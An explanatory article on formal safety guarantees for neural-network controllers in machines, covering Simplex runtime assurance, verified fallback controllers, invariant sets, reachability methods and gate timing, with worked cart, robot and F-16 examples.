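# Formal safety guarantees for learned controllers with a runtime fallback: what they assume and why few systems have them

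## Learned controllers, gates and fallbacks

A controller is the part of a machine that turns sensor readings into commands for motors, brakes or control surfaces. Engineers traditionally write controllers by hand, starting from equations that describe the machine. A learned controller is usually a neural network, trained by adjusting its parameters until it does its task well, and nobody has proved that its behaviour is safe. Runtime assurance is a way to use such a controller without that proof. Additional software monitors the controller while the machine runs and overrides it when danger is near.

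A formal safety guarantee for this arrangement is a mathematical proof that the machine stays out of danger, under assumptions the designers state in advance. The proof rests on the components around the neural network, so it need not cover what the network has learned. The guarantee holds only if those components have the properties the proof assumes.

### The parts and the order in which they act

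The classic form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture. It has an untrusted controller (here the learned one), a simpler trusted controller called the fallback, and a rule for switching between them. A monitor gives the rule either an alarm or an estimated probability that the system will stay safe. The monitor and switching rule together form the gate. Control engineers call the physical system being controlled, such as an aircraft, the plant.

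Papers use different names for the same two roles. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial, calls them the primary and backup controllers, while *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) calls them the advanced and baseline controllers.

Take a cart that drives straight towards a wall. Two numbers describe its state, the distance to the wall and the speed. A neural network drives, trained to get close to the wall quickly. The fallback only brakes, as hard as it can, until the cart stands still. Suppose that full braking takes 1 metre per second off the speed every second, that full acceleration adds as much, and that the cart receives a new command ten times a second. One control period then runs as follows:

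1. Sensors measure the distance and the speed.
2. The network computes a command, for instance full acceleration. The fallback computes its own command alongside, so that one is ready.
3. The monitor works out, from a model of the cart, where the network's command would leave the cart a tenth of a second later, and checks whether the fallback could still stop it from there.
4. If it could, the switching rule passes the network's command to the motor. If not, the fallback's command goes to the motor instead.
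5. The cart moves for a tenth of a second, and the cycle starts again.

The third step checks the next state rather than the present one. A cart moving at 2 metres per second needs 2 metres to stop, so if it is 2.1 metres from the wall, the fallback can still stop it in time. But after another tenth of a second of full acceleration, it is moving at 2.1 metres per second and needs 2.2 metres to stop, with only about 1.9 metres left. A gate that checked only the present state would allow that command, and the cart would hit the wall. Hobbs and colleagues, who use the same wall problem as a running example, call this look-ahead a probe step.

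As an alternative to switching, Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that change the untrusted command only as much as safety requires, which gives smoother control than an abrupt switch to the fallback. These filters need much the same things as a switch, namely a model of the plant and a set of states from which a safe command always exists.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, a Simplex system, has flown on F-16 fighters since 2014, with a human pilot in place of the learned controller. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take in a fixed recovery manoeuvre, which is to roll to wings level and then pull up. When that path, with a buffer, meets the terrain, the system flies the manoeuvre. This gate uses no model of the pilot, so it would not need a model of a neural network either. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed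 out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and the system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### From safe upgrades to neural networks

The architecture predates the current interest in neural controllers, and its inventors were trying to solve a different problem. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) described factories that left known improvements unused because changing the control software might stop production. In one of their anecdotes, the last attempt to modify the code had shut down the whole process.

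The usual protection, several computers running copies of the same program and voting on the output, did not make it safe to install new software. If a minority of the computers got the new software, the others outvoted it, and if a majority got it and it had a bug, the system failed. Sha and colleagues proposed letting the old and new controllers disagree about commands and judging the new one by whether the plant stayed within its permitted states. They demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a controller keeps correcting it. Audience members could rewrite the control program and insert bugs while the pendulum was running.

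Three years later Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the idea to a machine that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing. Lui Sha, a co-author of both papers, generalized it in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which pairs a simple "high-assurance" subsystem with a complex "high-performance" one. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which carries a sophisticated new flight controller and a secondary one based on the older 747. According to Foo's slides on the article, it already listed neural networks among the hard-to-verify technologies that belong in the complex subsystem. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, described the approach as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

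Simplex suits learned controllers for the same reason it suits upgrades. Its safety argument does not depend on the contents of the untrusted controller, so a new version does not require a new proof. This helps more with a network that engineers retrain every week than with a factory program that changes once a year. The alternative is to prove properties of the network directly, but Hobbs and colleagues note that deep networks are often too complex for this.

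Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) add practical reasons in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. Neural networks can give wrong outputs on unfamiliar or deliberately manipulated inputs. They also run on large software stacks that attackers can exploit in many ways, and on hardware that favours average speed over predictable timing. A correct output that arrives late can destabilise a fast plant. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) place a Simplex layer at the bottom of a proposed scheme for vehicles and robots that use foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind current language and vision systems. The paper is a research agenda and does not yet provide proofs.

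Hobbs and colleagues present runtime assurance as a way to add confidence, but they still expect designers to have some confidence in the primary controller. Nobody in this literature recommends putting an arbitrary network behind a gate without further scrutiny.

### What a guarantee states

In ordinary engineering usage, verification is any activity that determines whether a system meets its requirements, including testing. Formal verification has a narrower meaning: a proof, about a mathematical model of the system, that covers every case the model allows. A formal guarantee needs such a proof, so a "verified" fallback is one that has a proof specifying the states from which it works.

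The safe set, written *S*, contains the states in which no safety constraint is violated. For the cart these are all states with a positive distance to the wall, at any speed. Some of them are hopeless. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no brake will save it. The states from which the fallback does keep the system safe form the recoverable set, which can be much smaller. (Readers who go to the tutorial should know that it calls *S* the constraint set and keeps "safe set" for a smaller set that the system can be made to stay inside.)

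A guarantee also needs a horizon *T*, the number of control periods that it covers. At ten commands a second, a ten-minute drive has a horizon of 6,000. If *x*ₜ stands for the state after *t* periods, the system is safe over the horizon when

*x*ₜ ∈ *S* for every *t* = 0, 1, …, *T*.

One collision anywhere in the run makes the statement false, however good the other 5,999 periods were.

Some proofs cover an unlimited time horizon, which is how Hobbs and colleagues define safety, but these proofs are harder to get. One common method computes all the states that the plant could reach under the fallback, step by step, until further steps add no new states. Maderbacher and colleagues explain that the method has to overestimate the reachable states to avoid missing any, and that these overestimates accumulate, so the computation sometimes never reaches that point. The proof then covers only a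 bounded time.

Guarantees also differ in how they treat chance. A deterministic guarantee holds for every disturbance that the model allows, however unlikely. Suppose that slopes and draughts can change the cart's acceleration by at most 0.1 metres per second squared. The proof must then cover the case in which they work against the brakes at full strength until the cart stops. This increases the stopping distance at 2 metres per second from 2 metres to about 2.2. The guarantee does not cover disturbances above the stated limit.

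A probabilistic guarantee allows some failures and bounds their chance:

P(*x*ₜ ∈ *S* for every *t* = 0, 1, …, *T*) ≥ 1 − *δ*.

With *δ* = 0.01, the chance that a run contains a collision is at most one in a hundred. *δ* applies to the whole run, not to each command, which matters a great deal when a run has 6,000 commands. The probability must also be defined over something specific, such as the distribution of starting states and disturbances. Designers often settle for this weaker guarantee when the monitor depends on a camera or is itself a trained network, because they rarely have a hard limit on the errors of either.

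Both kinds of guarantee differ from a good test record. If the cart completes 1,000 independent runs without touching the wall, we can say with 95% confidence that the chance of a collision is below about 0.3% per run. That bound applies only to runs drawn from the same conditions as the tests, so the tests no longer support it if the floor changes or the network is retrained.

Testing also quickly becomes impractical where requirements are strict. According to Hobbs and colleagues, commercial aviation requires designers to deal with any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours. By the same arithmetic, showing through testing alone that a failure is rarer than that would take about three billion hours without one, or some 340,000 years of flying.

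Nesti and colleagues tested neural controllers behind a safety monitor on a pendulum and a small rover, and the fallback prevented failures that the networks would have caused. They derived the pendulum's switching boundary from equations, but found no equations that covered the rover's dangerous situations, so they used limits on its speed and its distance to obstacles. The results are encouraging for those two machines, but they do not show how either would behave in untested runs. A high score for the network alone is even weaker evidence that the whole system is safe. Zheng and colleagues point out that strong benchmark performance by one model does not establish that the integrated system behaves correctly, because errors enter at every boundary between sensing, planning and action.

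### How a gated system can still fail

The monitor can trigger the fallback too late. If the cart travels at 2 metres per second and the monitor reacts with 1.8 metres left, the cart hits the wall at about 0.6 metres per second even though the fallback brakes perfectly. The monitor may react late because of a misread distance, a slow computation, or calibration error, where it overestimates the chance of safety. Switching at the edge of the safe set is always too late for a moving cart. Foo makes a similar point about stopping a car just before it reaches a wall.

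If a gate hands over very early, people may turn it off. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot, interviewed during the development of the F-16 system, thought a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to do so. The designers therefore asked pilots to dive at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. They used the results to define a recovery as nuisance-free if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

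Even a timely alarm is useless if the fallback does not work. This failure is easy to overlook because fallbacks are simple and therefore look trustworthy. According to Maderbacher and colleagues, the original work on Simplex and many recent papers assume a verified fallback and a correct switching rule. Without that verification, they argue, the architecture loses all the safety guarantees it was meant to provide. A fallback can also do harm when it acts on bad data. The designers of the F-16 system had to make sure that a failed navigation unit could not cause the system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground.

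The model of the plant may be wrong. Every number in the cart example depends on brakes that slow the cart by 1 metre per second each second. If worn brakes manage only 0.8, stopping from 2 metres per second takes 2.5 metres, and a gate designed for 2 metres will hand over too late every time, even with no fault in its software. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that physical failures change how the plant responds, so a Simplex design made for the intact plant may stop working. Designers can widen the range of disturbances that the proof covers, but the gate will then intervene more often.

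Finally, the learned controller may bypass the gate and reach the actuators. If the network's program can write directly to the cart's motor, the motor may follow the network even when the monitor raises an alarm and the fallback issues the right command. Sha and colleagues addressed this problem in 1995 with a design in which a module's application programs can communicate only with one another and with the safety unit. The safety unit handles all other communication and, where needed, device input and output. They called this restriction a necessary condition for holding an untrusted program in a safe state. They also considered that a faulty program could use so much processor time that the safety unit cannot run, and suggested giving the safety unit higher priority.

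Nesti and colleagues build the same separation with current tools. They use a hypervisor, a thin layer of software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. One virtual machine runs the neural network on Linux. A second, safe virtual machine handles the sensors, monitor, fallback and actuators, so the network's commands have to pass through it to reach the motor.

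## How a fallback controller is verified

Once a fallback has been proved to work from a given set of states, a gate can hand control to it from any state in that set. Most of the work is in finding the set, because its shape depends on both the machine's physics and the fallback's commands.

### Safe states that are already lost

If the cart has stronger brakes than before, which slow it by 5 metres per second every second, and drives at 10 metres per second, it needs *v*²/(2*a*) = 100/10 = 10 metres to stop, where *v* is its speed and *a* its deceleration. At 8 metres from the wall, its state is still in the safe set *S* because it has not hit anything, but it can no longer avoid the wall. Even with full braking, the best available command, it hits the wall after 1.1 seconds at about 4.5 metres per second.

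To state this in general, write the plant as *x*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *u*ₜ, *w*ₜ), where *u*ₜ is the command and *w*ₜ is a disturbance from the set *W* that the model allows. The fallback is a function *b* that turns a state into a command. Its recoverable set is

*R* = { *x*₀ ∈ *S* : with *u*ₜ = *b*(*x*ₜ), *x*ₜ ∈ *S* for every *t* ≥ 0 and all disturbances in *W* }.

A set *I* is invariant under *b* if a system that starts in *I* never leaves it, that is, if *f*(*x*, *b*(*x*), *w*) ∈ *I* for every *x* in *I* and every *w* in *W*.

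*R* is invariant, because a state from which the fallback stays safe forever can only lead to other such states. Any other invariant set inside *S* lies within *R*, so engineers don't have to compute *R* exactly and can use any such set that is large enough to be useful. A computed set smaller than *R* makes the gate intervene earlier than necessary, but one that contains lost states makes the guarantee false, so sound methods err on the small side.

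When the cart is moving forwards at a distance *d* from the wall, *R* contains the states with *d* > *v*²/10. This set depends on the fallback. One that brakes half as hard needs 20 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, rather than 10. Hobbs and colleagues use the term viability kernel for the largest set that any controller could keep invariant inside *S*. With full braking, the cart's *R* equals this kernel, but for an aircraft that always flies the same recovery manoeuvre, *R* may be much smaller than the kernel.

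### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

Simulating the fallback from one state settles the matter for that state only. A certificate function can settle it for a whole region.

A Lyapunov function *V* gives every state a number, like an energy, that is zero at a resting point, positive elsewhere, and falls along every path the system takes under the fallback. The region where *V*(*x*) ≤ *c* is then invariant, since *V* would have to increase for a path to leave it. If the region fits inside *S*, the proof is complete. The designer supplies the equations of motion under the fallback's control law and gets back *V* and a level *c*.

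Hobbs and colleagues give a small example in which a mass has position *x*₁ and velocity *x*₂, and both must stay between −1 and 1. The fallback commands an acceleration of −*x*₁ − *x*₂, which acts like a spring and a damper. They certify it with the function *V* = 1.2*x*₁² + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 1.1*x*₂². Its rate of change along the motion is −0.2*x*₁² − 2*x*₂², which is negative everywhere except at rest. The region *V* ≤ 1 is an ellipse that covers about 69% of the permitted square. Some of the states outside it cannot be recovered. At (1, 1), for example, the mass is at its position limit and moving outwards. At (1, −1) the mass is moving back towards the centre and the fallback recovers it, but the certificate still excludes this state because *V* is 2.1 there.

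When a system's equations are linear, the designer can routinely find a Lyapunov function by solving one matrix equation, which has 78 unknowns for a system with 12 state variables. No general method exists for nonlinear systems. When the equations are polynomials, sum-of-squares optimization can search for a polynomial Lyapunov function *V* by requiring both *V* and its rate of decrease to be sums of squares, which cannot be negative. For a condition of degree six, the matrix in this search grows from 10 rows with two state variables to 455 with 12. Hobbs and colleagues rate the amount of computation required as moderate to high.

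A stable fallback controller can still be unsafe. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that follows its path stably but swings into an obstacle on the way. Removing the dangerous states from the region where the fallback is stable is not enough, because the system may still pass through them on its way back. The remaining region must also be invariant, meaning that the fallback keeps the system inside it once it starts there.

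A barrier certificate proves safety without requiring the system to settle anywhere. It is a function *h* for which the region *h*(*x*) ≥ 0 lies inside *S* and, wherever *h* = 0, the fallback keeps *h* from decreasing. Under mild smoothness conditions, Nagumo's theorem then implies that the region is invariant. For the cart, a suitable function is *h* = *d* − *v*²/10, the distance that would be left if the cart braked fully until it stopped. Under full braking *d* changes at the rate −*v* and *v* at the rate −5, so *h* changes at the rate −*v* + (*v*/5) × 5 = 0. A cart that starts braking with *h* = 2 therefore stops 2 metres from the wall. If the brakes deliver only 4 metres per second squared, *h* changes at the rate −0.2*v*, so it decreases while the cart is moving and the certificate fails.

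Designers can also build the fallback from the function. A control barrier function is a function *h* for which, in every state, at least one available command keeps the rate of change of *h* above −*α*(*h*), where *α* is an increasing function with *α*(0) = 0. So *h* may fall quickly deep inside the region but not at all on its edge. In *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020), the fallback chooses, from the commands that satisfy this condition, the one that raises *h* fastest. Each pair of neighbouring robots has its own function, so no function has to cover the state of the whole group. Because the robots cannot coordinate their commands, the design splits each pair's condition in half, and each robot must satisfy one half.

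The proof requires every robot to have a command that meets all the conditions at once. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) warn in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that conflicting conditions or limited actuators can leave a robot with no such command. They describe constructing a valid barrier function for a nonlinear system with limited actuators as an open problem.

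### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Lyapunov and barrier methods usually start from a guess about the form of the function. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the set without one. Its inputs are a model of the plant, the limits on commands and disturbances, and a margin *l*(*x*) that is positive inside *S* and zero or negative outside. For each state, the computation finds the smallest margin along the path ahead, assuming the best possible commands and the worst possible disturbances:

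*V*(*x*) = max (over commands) min (over disturbances) min (over 0 ≤ *τ* ≤ *T*) *l*(*x*(*τ*)).

The states with *V* > 0 are those from which some controller can keep the system safe for the time *T*. If *l* is the cart's distance to the wall, then *V* = 2 when the cart is 12 metres away and moving towards the wall at 10 metres per second, and *V* = −2 when it is 8 metres away at the same speed. The computation works backwards from time *T* in small steps and also finds the best command in each state, so it produces both a fallback and its recoverable set. It also works for nonlinear plants.

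The difficulty is that a computer stores *V* on a finite grid, and a grid with *M* points along each of *n* state variables has *Mⁿ* points. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) calculates this number for *M* = 101. The table extends the calculation to twelve variables and assumes 8 bytes per point.

| State variables | Example | Grid points | Memory for one time step |
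|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | the cart | 10,201 | 82 kilobytes |
| 4 | a robot moving on a floor | about 10⁸ | 0.8 gigabytes |
| 6 | an arm with three joints | about 10¹² | 8.5 terabytes |
| 12 | an arm with six joints | about 10²⁴ | 9 trillion terabytes |

A coarser grid saves memory, but a strict proof has to bound the error from interpolating between grid points. Chen and Tomlin (2015), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, put the practical limit at about five dimensions. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of the field, also calls direct application intractable in most cases. Chen and Tomlin's remedy applies to systems that split into parts that do not influence one another, which few machines do. For three independent parts with two variables each, it needs 30,603 grid points instead of a trillion and still reconstructs the full solution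 exactly.

### Plans that end in a small invariant set

Model predictive control avoids the grid by planning only from the machine's current state. In every control period, an optimizer uses the model to plan the next *N* commands, and the machine carries out only the first. A finite plan doesn't guarantee safety after it ends, so designers require its last state to lie in a terminal set, a small set that some simple controller keeps invariant. The recoverable states are those with a plan that stays in *S* and ends in the terminal set.

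If a plan like this exists now, one also exists in the next period, because the optimizer can drop the command just carried out and append one from the simple controller. The robust version of the method replaces each predicted state with the set of all states that the disturbances could produce. All these sets must fit inside *S*, and the last must also fit inside the terminal set. Designers also tighten the limits along the plan so that the shortened plan still works after any disturbance the model allows.

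With this method, the designer has to find only a small invariant set in advance, which Hobbs and colleagues say is much easier than finding a large one. However, the method checks one state at a time instead of computing the whole recoverable set, and the optimizer must finish each check within the control period. This is usually feasible for linear plants with linear limits, but for nonlinear plants the optimizer may fail to find a plan even when one exists.

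For the cart, the terminal set can be every state in which it stands still in front of the wall. A plan of ten commands covers one second and can slow the cart by at most 5 metres per second. No such plan can stop the cart from 10 metres per second, so the method would classify it as unsafe at that speed even 100 metres from the wall. A plan of twenty commands is long enough to stop it. Longer plans allow the method to classify more states as safe, but they take more computation, and their predictions are more sensitive to noise.

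### A certified fallback on a physical robot

Jäger and colleagues (2026) certified the fallback of a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. The fallback is a standard steering rule that aims at a point further along the path. Their model has two state variables, the sideways error and the heading error, and treats the curvature of the path as a range of possible values. They first certified a small ellipse around zero error, using a technique related to the Lyapunov method. Then they divided the remaining states into boxes and computed, for each box, an overestimate of the set of states the robot could pass through in the next 3.5 seconds. A box counted as recoverable if all the states in this set were within 1 metre of the path and the robot ended up in the ellipse. Otherwise the program split the box and tried again.

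This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for one configuration of the steering rule, and the search covered 24 configurations. At run time, the gate only checks whether a predicted state falls in a certified box. On the robot, its decision took an average of 0.028 milliseconds and at most 4.13 milliseconds of the 50-millisecond control period.

In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, with the steering command reversed for three seconds, the robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres. On the physical robot, with the gate still predicting one control period ahead, the largest errors ranged from 5.4 to 11.4 metres across the configurations and curvatures tested. The equations left out wheel slip, actuator delays and acceleration limits. Predicting 15 periods ahead reduced the largest error to under 0.69 metres in every configuration, but the team chose 15 by trial,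 so the physical robot's safety is supported by good test results but not yet proved.

### Black-Box Simplex: checking the plan instead of the controller

All the methods so far prove something about the fallback before the machine runs. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, drop this requirement. Their fallback may be wrong, because the gate checks each of its plans before relying on it. The gate always keeps one checked sequence of commands in store. One control period runs as follows:

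1. The learned controller computes a command for the present state.
2. The fallback computes a complete sequence that begins with the learned controller's command and continues with its own.
3. The gate uses the model to check that the system stays safe throughout the sequence, and also afterwards if the last command repeats for ever. Mehmood and colleagues call such a sequence permanently safe.
4. If the sequence passes, it replaces the stored one. If it fails, or if the check takes too long, the gate keeps the stored one.
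5. The first command of the stored sequence goes to the plant, and the gate removes it from the store unless it is the only one left.

Suppose the cart is 12 metres from the wall and moving at 10 metres per second, and the stored sequence consists of 20 braking commands followed by a command to stand still. The network now outputs full acceleration at 5 metres per second squared. After a tenth of a second, the cart would be moving at 10.5 metres per second with 10.975 metres left, and it would need 11.025 metres to stop. This plan would take the cart 5 centimetres into the wall, so the gate rejects it and the cart starts to brake. If the network had held the cart's speed instead, the cart would have had 11 metres left and needed 10, and the gate would have allowed the command. Holding the speed is a viable action, meaning that the system is still safe afterwards and the fallback still works.

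The safety proof is by induction. It assumes that the machine starts with a permanently safe command sequence in store and that the gate accepts only permanently safe sequences. After the plant carries out the first command, the rest of the sequence is permanently safe from the new state, because the check covered every disturbance. If the gate replaces that sequence, the new one is also permanently safe. The system is therefore safe at every step, regardless of what either controller computes.

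A gate that rejects every plan also satisfies this theorem, but the machine then follows its initial sequence forever. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second result, which they call transparency. The learned controller's command reaches the plant at every step if its commands are always viable, the fallback finds a permanently safe continuation whenever one exists, and the gate accepts every such continuation. A fallback that misses safe continuations makes the machine less useful, but the safety guarantee still holds.

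The design was tested in simulation on two systems. One was a group of robots that started on a circle with a radius of 10 units and crossed to the opposite side, with a required separation of 1.7 units. Both controllers used model predictive control without any safety proof. In a run with seven robots, the fallback produced a plan at step 11 in which the paths of two robots crossed. The gate rejected it, and all seven robots safely followed the sequence from the previous step instead. In a run with twelve robots, the gate rejected ten plans, but every robot reached its target, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

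The other system was a group of simulated F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle. The fallback consisted of neural networks that compress the tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers had designed those tables mainly for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other, when anything under 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. Black-Box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone failed again, while Black-Box Simplex kept a minimum separation of 1,500.5 feet. In a case with four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks alone forced the aircraft 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them pass at 1,600 feet, much closer to their intended straight paths.

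The gate needs computation at run time and relies heavily on the model. For seven robots with 28 state variables, it took about 2 milliseconds to compute all the states that sensor errors or disturbances could lead to. That calculation is fast because the robots' equations are linear. For the F-16s, with 16 nonlinear state variables each, the gate simulated only a single future without disturbances, so the proof covers only aircraft that behave exactly as the model predicts. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. On one processor, that allows roughly 7 seconds of flight to be simulated for fifteen aircraft in the two seconds between decisions, but crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. Longer plans would need parallel processors or faster code. Adding disturbances would be harder still, and Mehmood and colleagues consider reachability computation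 currently intractable for large nonlinear systems.

Stored commands also do not adjust to new sensor readings, so small errors in the measured speed grow into large errors in position as the sequence runs. A fallback that keeps reading its sensors can correct these errors, so a proof about it can cover more states.

### Learned fallbacks and statistical verification

The fallback in the F-16 study used learned neural networks, and Black-Box Simplex required no proof about them. Researchers have proved some properties of such networks, such as which turn they output for given inputs, but Mehmood and colleagues point out that these properties do not imply that the aircraft avoid collisions. A gate that does not check complete plans needs the recoverable set to be computed in advance, and for systems with many state variables the usual approach is to learn that set too.

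DeepReach, on which *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) builds, trains a neural network to approximate the Hamilton-Jacobi value function without storing a grid. The trained network makes errors, and where it overestimates the value, lost states end up in the supposed recoverable set. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) corrects for this with conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from observed errors so that a new case exceeds it with at most a chosen probability. The result is a safety margin *δ*. Only states whose learned value exceeds *δ* stay in the set. With confidence 1 − *β*, the true value *V* then satisfies

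P(*V*(*x*) ≤ 0) ≤ *ε* for a state *x* drawn at random from the corrected set.

*β* is the chance that the sample was misleading, and *ε* is the share of the corrected set that may still be lost.

Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, certify a learned policy for a simulated drone race with 12 state variables. They start the drone from many pairs of nearby states, record how far the two paths drift apart, and subtract this drift from the safety margins. The theorem they use requires

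*N* ≥ (2/*ε*)(ln(1/*β*) + *d*)

samples, where *d* is the number of quantities being fitted, not the number of state variables. With *d* = 1, *ε* = 0.01 and *β* = 0.001, about 1,600 samples are enough, whether the system has two state variables or two hundred. This explains much of the method's appeal next to the grid.

The guarantee is correspondingly weaker. It bounds how often certified states are lost but does not rule out losing any particular one, and the lost states may all lie in a narrow corridor that the drone flies through on every lap. The bound holds only for states drawn in the same way as the samples. If the machine visits some states up to *k* times as often as the sampling did, the bound on its risk rises to *kε*, and designers rarely know *k*. Smith and colleagues bound the probability that a sampled state is both certified and lost, so if the certified region contains only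 a tenth of the sampled states, a bound of 1% still allows one certified state in ten to be lost.

More samples can in principle close such gaps, but the number needed can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, *n*. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) studies how many random samples are needed to locate every part of a reachable set, the set of states where the system can end up after a time *T*, to within a distance *r*. The number grows as (*e*^(*LT*)/*r*)ⁿ, where *L* limits how fast neighbouring paths can separate, and the paper proves that no way of processing independent random samples avoids this growth in the worst case. For *LT* = 1, a starting set with a radius of 10*r* and an allowed failure chance of 1%, the lower bound is about 360 samples for two state variables, 12 million for six and nearly 10¹⁴ for twelve. Particular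 systems may need far fewer, and the bound does not cover methods that choose each new sample based on earlier ones. In the paper's experiments on a simulated robot arm, such a method needed fewer samples, but performance still got worse as the dimension rose.

When the model of the plant is also learned, verification has to account for the model's errors. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) puts conformal error intervals around a learned model's predictions and computes which states the system could reach within them. This verifies, at a chosen confidence level, that the system is likely to remain in the safe set for *K* steps. The guarantee ends at step *K*, so a fallback that has to work indefinitely would still need to bring the system by then to a state from which it can remain safe.

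### What the fallback needs from the machine

The actuators must be strong and fast enough to carry out the commands in the proof. In the mass example, Hobbs and colleagues limit the acceleration to 1, but the fallback's formula commands up to 1.27 inside the certified ellipse. The certificate still holds in this case because *V* still falls when the acceleration is capped at 1, but a designer has to check this separately. Delays also matter, since the collision-avoidance networks assume turns of 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, while a real F-16 has to roll before it begins to turn.

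The sensors a fallback uses must keep working through the fault that triggers the fallback. If a blinded camera caused the alarm, a fallback that steers by the same camera will not work. The cart's fallback needs no sensors to brake, and a stored Black-Box sequence can also run without them, provided the measurements were correct when the gate checked it. For the delivery robot, even the choice of certified set depends on an estimate of the curvature of the path ahead. Jäger and colleagues averaged this estimate over many waypoints to suppress noise, and note that averaging can underestimate sharp bends and so miss a danger.

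Finally, the state the fallback leaves the machine in has to be safe for as long as the machine stays there. Ground vehicles can stop, and Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car should first steer to the side of the road. If the model leaves out other traffic, a car stopped in a motorway lane counts as safe. Fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so designers let them circle, as the simulated F-16s do in their initial plan. The proof assumes they can circle forever, but a real aircraft runs out of fuel. For this reason, Hobbs and colleagues include fuel as a state variable in a spacecraft example. They also warn that a resting state can be invariant and still fragile, since a tiny push may move the system out of it. A cart standing on a slope, for example, needs a brake to hold it there.

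## When the gate hands over control

The gate has to hand over while the state is still in the recoverable set *R*, so it checks where a command would lead by the end of the control period. In the notation of the previous section, a command *u* may pass in state *x* only if

*f*(*x*, *u*, *w*) ∈ *R* for every disturbance *w* in *W*.

If the check can't confirm that the learned controller's command keeps the next state in *R*, the gate sends the fallback's command to the actuators instead. A system that starts in *R* therefore stays there, because every command that passes the check keeps it in *R* and *R* is invariant under the fallback. If the machine could hit something between two decisions, the check also has to cover the states in between.

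### Looking one control period ahead

The cart from the previous section brakes at *b* = 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. Suppose that its motor can accelerate it by at most *a* = 2 metres per second squared, and that it receives a new command every *τ* = 0.1 seconds. If the gate lets full acceleration through, the cart covers 1.01 metres before the next decision and is then moving at 10.2 metres per second. From that speed it needs 10.40 metres to stop, so the gate must hand over when about 11.4 metres are left. In general, full acceleration may pass only if

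*d* > *vτ* + *aτ*²/2 + (*v* + *aτ*)²/(2*b*).

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes three ways to carry out this check. The one that needs the least computation is to shrink *R* by the furthest that a command can move the state in one period, and to refuse every command once the state is outside the smaller set. For the cart, this means handing over at 11.4 metres whatever the network proposes. Alternatively, the gate can simulate the proposed command for one period, which would let the cart hold its speed until 11 metres, since it covers only 1 metre at that speed. If the model includes disturbances, a single simulation is not enough, and the gate has to compute the set of all states that the system could reach in one period.

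When a system has several fallbacks, a command may pass if at least one of them could recover the system afterwards. The gate then has to record which one. Jäger and colleagues tried this in simulation with two configurations of their delivery robot's steering rule, a slow one that can recover from more states and a fast one that recovers sooner. Having both available gave the learned controller slightly more room. The robot was on average 0.44 metres from its path when the gate intervened, compared with 0.41 metres for the slow configuration alone and 0.39 metres for the fast one alone.

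### What delay and measurement error add

Suppose a command reaches the cart's wheels 0.05 seconds after the measurement it is based on. If the gate lets the command through, the brakes cannot start to act until 0.15 seconds after the measurement, and the cart may accelerate for all of that time. With *τ* = 0.15, the formula gives 12.1 metres.

If the speed reading can be wrong by 0.3 metres per second and the distance reading by 0.2 metres, the gate has to use the highest speed and the shortest distance to the wall that those errors allow. This moves the handover to 13.0 metres.

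| What the gate allows for, cumulatively | Handover at 10 m/s |
|---|---|
| Braking only | 10.0 m |
| One control period of full acceleration | 11.4 m |
| A delay of 0.05 seconds | 12.1 m |
| Errors of 0.3 m/s in speed and 0.2 m in distance | 13.0 m |

These margins cover only the effects that the designer has thought of and can bound, and a model can leave out a lot. Jäger and colleagues' robot strayed several metres from its path when the gate checked one period ahead. They first looked for a better margin in a more detailed simulator that included wheel slip and sensor noise. There, checking ten periods ahead kept the robot within its 1-metre limit. On the physical robot, ten periods were enough with either fallback alone, but with both available the robot strayed up to 1.11 metres. The violations happened when the gate handed control directly to the faster fallback.

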